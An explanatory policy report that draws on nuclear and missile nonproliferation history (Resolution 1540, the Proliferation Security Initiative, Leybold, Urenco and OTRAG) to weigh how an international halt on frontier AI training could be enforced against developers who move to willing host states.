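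By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least a first report. A report can describe laws that a state merely intends to pass, so this figure shows participation more than compliance. The 1540 Committee (2011) reported continued improvement since 2004 but acknowledged that much work remained. In the 2022 review, implementation stood at 56 per cent worldwide, about 6 per cent higher than in 2016. According to a Stimson Center commentary for the resolution's twentieth anniversary, this is the share of boxes filled in on a standard form, across all countries. It does not measure whether the laws recorded on the form are thorough or enforced.

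In South-East Asia, where Khan's best-known workshop operated, six of ASEAN's eleven members had passed national export control laws, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter on the resolution.

Enforcement is the committee's weakest point. Its experts may not approach a government without an invitation, and the resolution provides no penalty for a state that does nothing. Members disagree about whether this should change. In Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2022), Russia warns against turning the committee into "an invigilator, controller or judge", while the United States complains that the experts need approval for each action and calls these limits "self-defeating constraints". In late 2025, the United States said that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

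Defenders answer that the resolution was meant to be cooperative. According to the Stimson Center's case study, the reporting has brought foreign, trade and finance ministries together, and sharing model laws has given states a common idea of what "appropriate" means. But detailed guidance has been slow to arrive. The Council asked the committee in 2011 to consider a technical guide, and the first one, on export controls, appeared only in 2025 or early 2026. Such cooperation suits a government that is willing but disorganised, but it gives no one leverage over a government that is protecting a supplier.

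Many governments lack the staff for all this. Global Issues' *Gaps Remain in U.N. WMD Resolution* (2014) reported that the form itself was complex enough to strain many states. According to the Stimson Center's commentary, states that need technical help also struggle to get it through the committee's system for matching requests with donors. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that countries with no weapons-related materials or industries do not need laws as strict as those of countries that have them, and that some may need little more than transit controls. That approach would have suited Dubai but not Malaysia, where an oil-services group made centrifuge parts even though the country had almost no nuclear industry.

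### The Council as lawmaker

The most serious objection in 2004 was that the Council's 15 members were writing permanent law for all other states, which normally take on such duties by signing treaties. India said the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked who would monitor the monitors. Others objected that the Council had bypassed the Conference on Disarmament and the General Assembly, where more states have a voice. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, mentions an open debate on 22 April 2004 and says the resolution "was not easily adopted".

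The sponsors made concessions, and the vote was unanimous. The final text refers to work through international and regional organisations, and one paragraph provides that nothing in the resolution alters anybody's rights or duties under the weapons treaties. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the draft changed from a plan for countering proliferation into a code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept. This makes the objection less alarming but does not answer it, because states without a veto still had to accept a law that the five could have stopped.

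The same feature would be attractive for an AI halt, because a Chapter VII resolution can bind a host state that refuses to sign a treaty. But the United States and China both have a veto, so the Council could impose a halt on other countries only after those two had agreed to it themselves.

### "Not acting under the lawful authority of any State"

The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities it covers. Without the exception for those acting under state authority, the resolution would have obliged the United States to outlaw the private contractors it hires to run plants that assemble and dismantle nuclear warheads. The contractors' staff can handle warheads for the government, but they would become non-state actors if they tried to build one on their own.

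The definition is less clear when a state has failed to forbid something. SCOPE broke no Malaysian law, but Malaysia had not authorised it to make centrifuge parts for Libya either. The natural reading is that silence does not amount to authority, so SCOPE would count as a non-state actor. Khan is harder to place because he ran a state laboratory for most of his career as a seller. He falls within the definition only if Pakistan's story that he acted alone is true.

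The exception does little harm for nuclear weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits much of what it allows. A non-weapon state that licensed a company to build a bomb would be breaking its promise not to acquire one. Only the recognised weapon states and the few countries outside the treaty could issue such a licence without breaching it.

An AI halt would have no second rule of this kind in a state that had not joined. Suppose the Council copied the wording of Resolution 1540 and required all states to ban non-state actors from training runs above the agreed scale. A frontier developer could then move to a state that rejects the halt, incorporate there, and obtain a licence to operate a large data centre and train models in it. Although privately owned, the company would legally be acting under the authority of a state, so the copied resolution would not require anyone to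 stop it. Because the definition of a non-state actor refers to "any" state, one willing government is enough, and a developer whose home state licensed its training would not have to move.

A better draft would drop the exception and require states to prohibit the training, whoever does it. The material controls in Resolution 1540 already work roughly this way, since they apply to goods regardless of who holds them. Because such a draft would also restrict governments' own AI projects, the permanent members would probably resist it.

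### Stopping and searching cargo

PSI grew out of an embarrassing incident in December 2002. A Spanish warship, acting on an American tip, stopped the So San on the high seas and found 15 Scud-type missiles from North Korea hidden on board, on their way to Yemen. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) explains that the boarding was legal because North Korea's registry listed no ship of that name. But Spain and the United States had no legal basis for keeping the cargo, and they let the ship go after Yemen claimed the missiles.

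President George W. Bush announced PSI the following May, with ten other countries as founding partners. It has no secretariat, budget or binding rules. States join by endorsing the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (2018), which the founders agreed in 2003. Participants agree not to carry weapons-related cargo to or from states and non-state actors of concern, to search suspect ships flying their own flag, and to share intelligence quickly. They also agree to stop suspect ships in their ports and waters, and to require suspect aircraft crossing their airspace to land for inspection. All of this applies only as far as national and international law permit.

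A government's power to stop a shipment depends on where the shipment is. It has most power in its own ports, where it can seize cargo that breaks its laws. On the high seas, a merchant ship is generally free to sail on unless the state whose flag it flies consents to a search, and PSI members promise only to "seriously consider" consenting. More than 70 per cent of commercial ships fly the flag of a country other than their owner's, so the United States has signed boarding agreements with 11 states, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the largest registries. These agreements typically give the flag state two hours to refuse. Permission to board does not always include permission to seize. Ships and aircraft on government service are exempt, so PSI could not have stopped the Pakistani military plane that reportedly collected missiles from North Korea in the summer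 of 2002.

By late 2025, 116 states had endorsed the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), according to a joint statement published by the Australian Department of Defence (2025). The initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) includes Malaysia, Turkey, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, all of which Khan's network had used, as well as Libya, one of its customers. Pakistan, South Africa, China, India and Russia are absent. China had also objected when the United States tried to write interdiction into Resolution 1540, and the drafters replaced "interdict" with "cooperative action". In a later resolution aimed at a single country, the Security Council went further and set out procedures for searching cargo to and from North Korea.

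### Credit for the BBC China

American officials presented the seizure of Libya's centrifuge parts as PSI's great success. Arms Control Wonk's *PSI Lacks Sweet Libya Skills* (2005) quotes Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice making the claim in May 2005. Two months later Wade Boese, in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, reported that the interdiction "did not occur because of PSI". Foreign officials and John Wolf, a former American assistant secretary of state, said it had not been a PSI operation. The Arms Control Association reported that Robert Joseph, a senior State Department official, was still citing the case in July 2006, and attributed some of the disagreement to PSI's vagueness. PSI has no organisation and no list of operations, so almost any joint seizure by its members can count as a PSI operation.

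The sceptics have the better case, because Britain and the United States had decided to shut down Khan's network before PSI existed. The two governments did use the method PSI recommends, relying on a cooperative shipowner and a friendly port. PSI may have made such requests easier to grant, but nobody has shown that Germany or Italy would have refused without it.

The other evidence is no stronger. Joseph claimed that PSI had played a key role in stopping more than 30 shipments. The Congressional Research Service replies that these shipments might have been stopped anyway, and that a rise in seizures could reflect more smuggling or better intelligence. Cirincione and Williams (2005), in *Putting PSI into Perspective*, called PSI "a good program that has been puffed up out of proportion", which seems fair.

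### Could either tool work for AI?

Diplomats have mostly treated AI as a new danger to be handled under the existing rules. Slovenia told the Council that advances in AI make it easier for weapons of mass destruction to reach non-state actors, and asked states to consider this when they write their laws. UNODA's newsletter reports that a Japanese-Philippine forum on export controls in March 2026 discussed AI and semiconductors as technologies that cross borders in both physical and intangible form. The Stimson Center's case study goes furthest by recommending Resolution 1540 as a model for cybersecurity. None of these proposes an AI version of the resolution or of PSI.

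In principle, interdiction could work on chips because they travel as cargo. A PSI for chips would need a new agreement, since the current one covers only weapons and related goods. It would also face the same problem as the So San interdiction, because a holdout in a sympathetic host state would be ordering legal goods for a legal business. The host government could claim the goods as its own or collect them in its own aircraft. Smugglers already move restricted chips covertly, but a company with a government behind it may not need to smuggle.

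Model weights are a much worse target for interdiction. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, makes a file of about one terabyte, which could leave the country over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than 15 minutes. A flag state has two hours to answer a boarding request. If the sender encrypts the file, an inspector who intercepts it cannot tell what it is. Seizing a copy would also achieve little, because the sender keeps the original. The BBC China's containers were worth stopping because Libya could not use parts it had never received and the network would have had to make them again.

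A copy on a portable drive physically crosses the border, but customs officers would need to know which traveller to search. The realistic place to stop weights is inside the company, through limits on who can copy them and how much data can flow out. A home state can impose those limits on a company within its reach, but not once the company has moved its files.

Remote computing involves no shipment, because a developer can send instructions to chips in another country and receive the results. The nearest equivalent to a shipping carrier is the cloud company that rents out the chips. The logistics group DHL, which met the 1540 experts in March 2026, screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists, and a cloud company could check its customers in much the same way. It could also cut off a customer in the middle of a training run, whereas a navy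 cannot intercept cargo that has already been delivered. But only the government with authority over the cloud company can make it do so. If the holdout owns the data centre and the host state approves of the work, other governments can intercept only the next delivery of chips.

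## Leybold and Urenco, lawful firms with enrichment technology

Most of the companies that worked for Khan's network were small, and some did not know what they were making. Leybold and Urenco, by contrast, were well-known European firms with valuable technology and much to lose. Leybold, a German maker of vacuum pumps and furnaces, equipped several secret weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, but within a few years it became stricter about exports than German law required. Urenco, the enrichment company whose designs Khan stole, has answered to three governments since it was founded.

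### Leybold's customers

Gas centrifuges spin in a near vacuum, so an enrichment plant needs many pumps and valves. Electron-beam welders, which also work in a vacuum, can join the rotor parts. Leybold sold such equipment to ordinary industry and, according to *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright 2002), to nuclear programmes in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa that were closed to inspectors. Albright and Hinderstein add Iran to the list.

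In The News' *Unsung heroes*, Khan described a friendly German supplier, probably Leybold (then Leybold-Heraeus), that sold him pumps, valves, welders and equipment for feeding uranium gas into centrifuges and collecting it. He called these "legal, legitimate deals" with export permits. Khan had a motive to say so, but he was buying before supplier governments agreed to control dual-use goods. Later orders look worse, as Albright reports lingering suspicions that Leybold knowingly sold Pakistan furnace equipment for making weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *Alleged Nuclear Exports*, a list of suspect German exports, includes Leybold's dealings with Pakistan between 1983 and 1986.

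Iraq bought three electron-beam welders from Leybold in the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors linked two of them, both made in Germany, to Iraq's centrifuge programme, according to *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993). Iraqi scientists had used the smaller one for research near Baghdad. The larger one was meant for a centrifuge factory at Al Furat but was still in its packaging when the war began, because an embargo had held up missing components. The third, from Leybold's American subsidiary, went to the Iraqi military in 1988. The inspectors first believed that the German welders had special fittings for holding centrifuge rotors, which would have meant that Leybold knew their purpose. Leybold replied that the fittings were standard tube holders, and the inspectors called this "plausible" after seeing the company's evidence.

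An Iraqi official's report of negotiations in the mid-1980s is harder to explain away. Albright reads it as clear evidence that Leybold's staff knew Iraq wanted a foundry to make uranium metal for nuclear weapons, and that they may not have cared. Iraq did not buy the foundry. Leybold has denied knowingly exporting to any weapons programme, and American and German investigations led to no successful prosecution. Leybold officials did concede that many of the company's products had reached Iraq's centrifuge programme, and that weak German law and staff attitudes had discouraged checks on where orders went.

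Expertise also left Leybold through its former employees. Lerch and Geiges, who later worked on the Libyan order, both started at the company, according to Bunn's *Countering Nuclear Black Markets by Strengthening Nonproliferation Culture*. DW reports that Lerch had been suspected since the 1980s of taking blueprints from the joint British, Dutch and German enrichment plant in the Netherlands, though no court convicted him of it.

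### Germany changes its export law

German law had given firms a right to export, so they could claim a licence unless a rule prevented it. Rietz (2002), a lawyer who represented companies that had sold illegally to Iraq, recalls in *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium* that the licensing office handled around 100,000 applications a year with about 85 employees. He adds that many early prosecutions led to little or no punishment because the penalties were weak.

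Two scandals forced a change. In 1989 Libya's purchases for a chemical weapons plant at Rabta came to light, and after the Gulf War inspectors uncovered extensive German deliveries to Iraq. The Institute for Science and International Security's *H+H Metalform* describes how, in 1987, Iraq secretly acquired half of the German company of that name, which went on to supply Iraq's missile and centrifuge programmes.

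Germany reformed its export controls between 1989 and February 1992, the federal government reported to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1992). Courts could impose up to 15 years in prison for the worst export crimes, with a two-year minimum that ruled out suspended sentences, and could confiscate the full proceeds of an illegal sale. With a judge's permission, customs investigators could open letters and tap telephones once there were signs that someone was planning an offence. Each exporter had to make a top manager personally responsible for its internal controls and replace that person after a serious violation.

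Germany also adopted a catch-all control, which applied when an exporter knew that the buyer would use the goods to make weapons. This dealt with buyers who split an order into parts too ordinary to appear on a control list. Germans who helped to develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons abroad also faced the same 15-year maximum sentence, because the government considered exporting "heads" no less dangerous than exporting goods. It told parliament that no other country had gone so far.

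Enforcement grew at the same time. The licensing office had about 70 people working on exports before the reform and 228 by early 1992, and parliament had approved hiring 202 more. Company audits rose from 405 in 1989 to 1,051 in 1991. About 18 million consignments still left the country each year.

Rietz doubts that any such system can stop a determined liar. A firm that wanted to sell to Iran could name a customer in Turkey and would certainly get its licence. The catch-all control depends on proving what an exporter knew, which is hard when the buyer hides its purpose. He also admits that he used the courts' unfamiliarity with export law to bargain for fairly mild sentences. But judges could be strict, and in 1998 a Stuttgart court imprisoned a man who had sent Khan's laboratory the thin tubes that draw enriched gas out of a centrifuge. He had left the tubes straight, and the defence argued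 that unfinished tubes were not centrifuge parts, but the court answered that anyone could bend them by hand.

Companies could also get round German law by exporting through subsidiaries in France, Britain, Portugal or Greece. Critics warned that allied countries would pick up the lost contracts and that firms would move production abroad. The German government told parliament in 1992 that its reform could succeed only if all important exporting countries adopted similar standards. A European Union regulation narrowed the differences between members' rules in 2000.

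### Leybold's charter

Leybold began to change before the new law was complete. In October 1990 it brought in new managers under Horst Heidsieck and fired some of its staff, including one very senior official. It opened a central export-control office in May 1991. In March 1992 its board announced the Leybold Charter, which puts nonproliferation ahead of commercial interests. Under the Charter, the company turns down even a legal sale if it has reason to believe that a customer in a country of concern will use the goods to develop nuclear weapons or missiles to carry them, or if it cannot resolve its doubts about this.

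Leybold's staff had to fill in a form at each stage of a sale, from the first price request to shipment. One form had 26 questions, such as whether the customer was offering unusually good terms and whether Leybold's people could see the rest of the plant. The shipping department could not release anything without the export-control office's signature, even to a customer in Germany. By 1993 the office had dealt with about 3,500 cases. Its records helped it catch buyers who came back under another name. After it refused an order from India, the same request arrived from a trading company in Bangkok, and later from a firm in Moscow.

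Some refusals hurt long-standing customers. In 1992 Leybold stopped supplying Israel's Soreq nuclear research centre with spare parts for about 100 pumps it had sold there over 20 years, although German law allowed the sale. It also declined to start up a furnace it had already sold to an Indian nuclear fuel complex. India's Department of Atomic Energy threatened to reconsider all business with the firm, and Leybold paid a substantial penalty. The policy cost it tens of millions of marks in lost orders, which it expected to make up elsewhere.

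A company can refuse only the customers it suspects, and at first governments gave Leybold little help identifying them. Neither Germany nor the United States had a central database of front companies, and much of what they knew was classified. Bunn describes a better relationship later, when officials warned the firm about suspected front companies and the firm passed on suspicious enquiries. Such cooperation was still unusual in 2011. Writing in *Global Trade Control*, Wirtz (2011), then in charge of export control at Leybold's parent company, Oerlikon, complained that many firms received suspicious enquiries and did nothing with them. He wanted firms to report them in confidence, preferably to authorities with no legal duty to investigate.

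### Law, reputation or conviction

Leybold's *Declaration of the Enduser* (2017), a form for customers, describes the company as "solely motivated by our conviction" that it is helping nonproliferation. That is hard to accept, because Leybold changed its policy only after years of hostile reporting and open criticism from the US Defense Department and the CIA. By its own account, it had lost significant business in Japan and the United States because of the bad press. Some American officials called the new policy hypocritical.

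Bunn attributes the change to the discovery of the company's equipment in Iraq and the American criminal investigation that followed, a shock that threatened the company. The dates do not quite fit, because Heidsieck's team took over in October 1990, after the bad press and lost sales of the 1980s but before the war began. The revelations from Iraq probably helped the new managers go further than they otherwise could have.

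The law explains less of Leybold's change. It required Leybold to have a responsible executive and an internal control system, but not to refuse Soreq. Other German exporters worked under the same rules, and Bunn notes that many companies with sensitive technology never went through a comparable change. American pressure may account for some of the difference. Leybold told India that US authorities had "strongly advised against" starting up the furnace, though they had no jurisdiction over it. An American prosecutor was investigating a Leybold subsidiary at the time, so the company had reason to take the advice seriously.

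Concern for its reputation seems to have started Leybold's reform, but managers' belief in the policy better explains why it lasted after the newspapers lost interest. The Charter was still in force in 2017, a quarter of a century after the scandal, and it still applied to sales that needed no licence. A good reputation was still worth having, but Leybold could probably have kept it by simply obeying the law.

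### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Urenco never had to decide for itself how far to restrain its sales. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands drew up a declaration on joint enrichment in November 1968, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE. They signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it came into force in July 1971. Urenco became an English private company in August 1971.

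The UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971) commits the three governments to ensuring that nothing from their collaboration helps any non-nuclear-weapon state, including West Germany and the Netherlands, to acquire nuclear weapons. The joint companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, even for Britain, which already had them.

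A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, supervises the work. It decides whether technical information, licences, equipment or enriched uranium may leave the three countries, and it approves the sites of major plants and any change in the make-up of the joint companies. Its decisions must be unanimous, so any one government can block a transfer. The committee can issue directives that the companies must carry out, but according to Urenco's *Governance* it has no role in daily operations.

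The treaty also restricts the governments. None of them may engage in or assist commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the collaboration, and a government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, which have four months to accept. In return, the companies must do their best to meet every order from customers in the three countries. They must meet an order if the customer's government or local industry covers any shortfall in finance for new capacity. These supply commitments left each government with little reason to want its own plant. After ten years any of the three could withdraw on a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy, safeguards and weapons would stay in force until the parties had arranged for them to continue.

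These rules were already in force when Khan took the designs, and they did not stop him.

The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the rest. In 2012 the Dutch government wanted to keep its share for security and nonproliferation reasons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). In May 2013 it agreed to sell, provided that nonproliferation, nuclear safety and the supply of fuel were secure. Dutch officials expected a better price if all the owners sold together, since the buyer would then control the company. The owners have kept their shares. Any buyer would have come under the treaty, and the Joint Committee would have had a say in the sale.

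Urenco needed a treaty to take its technology to a new country. Before Urenco could build a plant in the United States, the American government had to sign the Treaty of Washington, in July 1992, which applied the conditions of Almelo there and allowed classified information to enter the country. France signed a similar agreement, the Treaty of Cardiff, in 2005. Its nuclear company Areva owned Europe's largest enrichment plant, which used gas diffusion, an outdated and expensive method, according to the European Commission (2004). The UK government text of the treaty records that Areva planned to use Urenco's process and share in its centrifuge research through a joint venture. France accepted the Almelo principles, and European competition officials cleared the venture in 2006 on condition that the two firms remained rivals in selling enrichment.

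### What would carry over to a frontier developer

Leybold has more in common with companies that sell chips or rent out data centres than with a frontier developer. It could turn away some customers and hope to earn the money elsewhere, whereas a halt would stop a developer's main work. A chip seller could copy Leybold's system almost unchanged, including the questionnaires, the refusals on suspicion and the records used to expose rejected buyers. Public shame might also have less effect on a developer, because customers might well prefer the stronger model that came from breaking a halt, while equipping Iraq did not make Leybold's pumps more attractive to buyers.

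A catch-all control should work better on a developer than it did on exporters, because a developer knows what it is training, while German prosecutors had to prove that a seller knew what a distant buyer intended. In June 2026, the United States used export controls on an AI company's own models.

A rule like Germany's on specialists who work abroad would help with a developer that moved abroad. The home state could make it a crime for its citizens to train models above the agreed scale anywhere in the world, but it would still need custody of them to put them on trial. Germany could try Lerch because Switzerland arrested and extradited him, according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*. A host state that had invited the company would be unlikely to hand over its staff.

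Urenco's committee is a closer precedent for supervising an AI developer. Governments could require joint approval before model weights or training methods left the country, and require a host state to accept the same terms before a company built there. They probably would not have to buy the company. The German utilities' third of Urenco is subject to the same rules as the two governments' shares, so the supervision depends on the treaty rather than ownership.

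The timing would be harder to copy. The three Almelo governments wrote the rules before they set up the company, so no existing investor lost anything, and they promised to put all their commercial centrifuge work into that one enterprise. Today's frontier developers already have private shareholders and compete with one another. New rules would have to bind all of them at once, and a company that saw the rules coming could move its weights abroad first. The developers would not have to merge, though, since Urenco and Areva shared centrifuge technology while competing for customers.

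The Treaty of Almelo also had an easier aim than a halt would. It promotes Urenco's work, subject to conditions, so the company gains from complying. A similar committee would be better suited to a joint project that governments exempted from a halt, or to training that resumed afterwards. The United States and China would find unanimity harder to reach than three Western European neighbours did in 1970. The Treaty of Washington was possible because the American government wanted the plant enough to accept the conditions. A host state that attracted a developer by promising to leave it alone would have to break that promise to sign.

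## OTRAG, a rocket company that moved from country to country

Unlike Urenco, which could not build in a new country until governments had signed a treaty, OTRAG, a West German rocket company of the same period, needed only a lease. The engineer Lutz Kayser founded it in 1974 to sell cheap satellite launches. He tested his rockets in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and then in Libya. OTRAG was not strictly a holdout, since no agreement forbade a private company to launch rockets. But it went abroad to carry on work that it could not do at home, as an AI company facing a halt might do.

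### A satellite launcher that resembled a missile

Kayser's earlier firm had received several million dollars in West German research grants between 1971 and 1974, and he kept the rights to the results. When the government lost interest, he turned to private investors. *African Deception*, an article by Robert Poole, the editor of the American magazine Reason, reports that about 600 of them had invested $26 million by 1978. OTRAG's chairman, Kurt Debus, had directed NASA's Kennedy Space Center.

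The rocket was deliberately crude. Each module had two tanks, made from ordinary steel pipeline tube, which fed diesel oil and nitric acid to two engines. Compressed air pushed the liquids out, so the rocket needed no pumps, and Volkswagen windscreen-wiper motors worked the valves. Bigger rockets used more modules, bundled together. Kayser planned a version for 1981 that could lift two tonnes to geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. He meant to charge $7 million to $15 million a launch. Forecasts at the time were $25 million for the American Space Shuttle and $40 million for the European Ariane.

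A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a long way. The United States launched most of its satellites on Thor, Atlas and Titan rockets, which were first developed as weapons. OTRAG's design added to the worry because a buyer could choose the range and payload by choosing the number of modules, and a poorer country could buy many of the parts anywhere. Poole replied that nobody would want such a missile because the propellants could not stay in the tanks for long without a risk of explosion, so crews would have to fuel it just before launch, in view of reconnaissance satellites. This argument is good for nuclear war between superpowers but weaker for regional wars. Libya bought about 80 Soviet Scud missiles in 1976, even though they used similar propellants.

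Washington and Moscow had another reason to dislike the company, because Kayser offered to launch reconnaissance satellites for any government, with cameras able to pick out objects three metres across. Only the two superpowers could then launch such satellites for others, and Reason reported that the Soviet Union wanted to write their monopoly into the UN's space treaty. Chinese officials approached OTRAG in 1977, and Kayser said he would be willing to serve them.

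He could develop the engines in West Germany. DLR, the German aerospace centre, ran them at its Lampoldshausen test site in 1972, and OTRAG later rented a stand there for some 2,600 firings. But test flights need a large area of empty land for failed rockets and dropped stages to fall on, which West Germany did not have. A site near the equator also suits geostationary launches. And under the 1954 Treaty of Brussels, West Germany could not produce long-range or guided missiles on its own soil, so a launch there would have started an argument about whether OTRAG's rocket was such a missile.

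### The lease in Zaire

On 26 March 1976 Zaire, under its dictator Mobutu Sese Seko, leased OTRAG about 100,000 square kilometres of Shaba province for 24 years. The company could take "all measures that it deems necessary" to exercise full power there. It could discipline its staff outside Zairean law and have the government remove residents it did not want. Zaire also agreed to close the area's airspace to all aircraft except its own and OTRAG's. Some 40,000 people lived in the region, according to an article from the Paris weekly *Jeune Afrique* in the US government series *Translations on Sub-Saharan Africa* (JPRS, 1979).

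In return, Mobutu was to get a free experimental reconnaissance satellite and a discount on later launches. Kayser said Mobutu wanted to "see every mouse on both sides of his frontier". Jeune Afrique reported a rent of $37.5 million a year plus a share of revenue, but Poole wrote that the contract specified only 5 per cent of launch revenue, starting in 1980, which he estimated at $6 million a year. Mobutu's government was close to bankruptcy and would have been tempted by either sum.

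OTRAG launched its first rocket, a bundle of two modules, on 17 May 1977. Reason called the test a complete success and gave the altitude as 20 kilometres, while Jeune Afrique reported that the rocket reached 10 kilometres before it began to tumble. A second rocket flew successfully in May 1978, according to The Week's *How a German firm and African dictator tried to launch satellites* (2020). The next one crashed soon after take-off in June, with Mobutu watching.

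### Tad Szulc's allegation

By then many people believed that OTRAG was not really a private company. In the March 1978 issue of Penthouse, the former New York Times correspondent Tad Szulc alleged that West Germany was using it as a front to test cruise missiles and intermediate-range ballistic missiles, with American approval and help. He argued that the treaty limited production on German soil but not production by Germans elsewhere. The magazine had announced the story on 13 December 1977 in a press release, which survives in the CIA's *Penthouse News Release on German Missile Range in Zaire* (1977). Szulc put the cost of the site at $300 million, most hidden in the West German defence budget, and named the aircraft makers Dornier and Messerschmitt as the real builders.

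His evidence was thin. He relied on unnamed officials and on a photograph of a cruise missile at the 1977 Paris air show, which unnamed specialists thought showed African terrain. His best argument rested on the lease, which he called an unprecedented waiver of sovereignty and compared to the Panama Canal treaty.

Poole found numerous mistakes in Szulc's account. Szulc mistook square kilometres for square miles, and believed that OTRAG claimed to be researching weather satellites, when it was openly building a launcher. He also misspelled the name of an aerospace company the same way the Paris magazine Afrique-Asie had in August 1977, which suggests he got much of the story there. OTRAG said it manufactured its modules in Stuttgart and only assembled and launched them in Zaire. Its photographs showed one runway and a launch pad with a hoist made of logs.

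The best evidence against Szulc's claim came from Soviet satellites, two of which passed over the site in July 1977. Bhupendra Jasani, an analyst at the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, told a British newspaper that their pictures would have shown nothing resembling a military rocket. Neither superpower ever published a photograph showing anything like one there.

Poole was sympathetic to OTRAG. His magazine championed free enterprise and had praised the company a few months earlier. He also knew that a company could be a front, because in 1974 he had celebrated the industrialist Howard Hughes's ocean-mining venture, which turned out to be the CIA's cover for raising a sunken Soviet submarine. He suspected that American officials had misled Szulc to protect the superpowers' hold on reconnaissance satellites, but his sources for this were no better than Szulc's were for his own story.

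Internal American papers also count against Szulc. On 28 December 1977 the CIA's director told his staff to gather everything they had on OTRAG and to try to "confirm or deny" the specific allegations. Four months later, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked what the company was doing in Zaire and received the agency's "best assessment", according to the CIA's *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG* (1978). A small group of officials might have kept an American partnership in the project secret from both men, but otherwise it is hard to see why either would have needed to ask.

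Szulc was probably wrong, but suspicion was reasonable. West Germany had paid for the early research and rented out the test stand, and OTRAG's lease let it remove the inhabitants, a power few private firms have. Satellite photographs of a launch pad don't show who paid for the rocket or who will buy the next one. A government that saw a foreign AI company building a large data centre in a third country would have the same trouble telling whether the company's home state was behind it.

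### How Zaire came to cancel the lease

Within a month of the satellite passes, Pravda and left-wing journals in Europe were calling the site a military base, without proof. Afrique-Asie had meanwhile published the lease. Its editor credited Zairean rebels with obtaining it, while West German officials said East German intelligence had stolen a copy from Zaire's embassy in Bonn. In December 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, condemned the "missile testing center in Zaire" while receiving Angola's president. According to Szulc, the Soviet ambassador in Zaire also made a formal protest, and France asked Bonn to explain.

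Jeune Afrique reported that the leaders of Angola, a Soviet ally on Zaire's border, feared the rockets could hit their capital, Luanda, and told the rebels preparing to invade Shaba in 1978 to make OTRAG's site a priority target. The rebels did not capture the site. During the fighting, the London Observer reported, without giving sources, that East Germany was directing the attack to stop the rocket tests, a claim relayed in NZPA-Reuter's *Attack ‘aims to end rocket tests’*.

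After the crash in June, Mobutu was easier to persuade. The Week recounts that the Americans, the Soviets and the French all pressed him, and that he told Kayser's team they could stay if they launched no more rockets. According to Jeune Afrique, testing ended in August 1978 and the lease was cancelled in December. OTRAG left the country in 1979.

West Germany did not defend OTRAG. According to JPRS's translation, Bonn had come to see the company as a nuisance that was harming its relations with the East, and was satisfied when Zaire cancelled. Reason had already reported that the government was cool towards OTRAG, which would have competed with Ariane, a project West Germany was helping to pay for. The company's work had also exposed the government to an accusation of treaty-breaking that it could not easily disprove. A home state may therefore want to rein in a company abroad even if it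 does not object to the work itself.

By cancelling, Zaire lost its promised satellite and the rent, the true amount of which is unclear. In exchange, it restored relations with East Germany in January 1979 and met one of Angola's conditions for a reconciliation. OTRAG lost far more, as it no longer had a launch site and was nearly bankrupt. Its hopes then rested on Brazil, whose president turned it down around the time of a visit by the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt.

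Foreign governments pressured Mobutu, and OTRAG's lease, which was meant to last until 2000, ended after less than three years. They did not have to take the company to court or seize any of its property. Mobutu was a weak host, short of money and threatened on his borders, and OTRAG could offer him little except promises. A rich and stable state such as Austria, which offered an AI company a home in 2026, would be harder to pressure.

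### Libya

OTRAG's next host was Libya, which had oil money and Soviet weapons and cared little for American opinion. The dates are uncertain. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*, Libya invited the company in the late 1970s to develop a medium-range missile at a secret desert camp, and test flights took place in 1980. *Libya Missile Overview*, by the American research group NTI, dates the agreement to 1980. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, by the American researcher Deborah Ozga (1994), dates a test to 1981.

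The purpose of the work had also become more doubtful. In Zaire, OTRAG had hosted journalists and hired a publicity firm. In Libya, it was working for Muammar Gaddafi, who already owned Soviet missiles and wanted longer-range ones. Kayser may still have had satellites in mind, but his company could teach Libya how to build a rocket.

This time the pressure fell on the company's home state. The Wisconsin Project and NTI both attribute the withdrawal to the West German government, though the Wisconsin Project dates it to 1981 and NTI to two years after work began. b14643.eu's *OTRAG LV*, a web page sympathetic to Kayser that seems to rest largely on his word, attributes it to West Germany's entry into the international agreement on missile exports. That cannot be right as stated, because governments did not announce the agreement until 1987. Bonn may have given Kayser some earlier warning about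 exports, which he later remembered as the agreement. All three accounts still place the decisive pressure in Bonn.

NTI does not describe what form this pressure took. West German law gave the government few means of applying it before the reforms that began in 1989, and even the later offence of helping foreign weapons programmes might not have covered a satellite rocket. The government probably relied on persuasion and on Kayser's need for goods and goodwill from West Germany.

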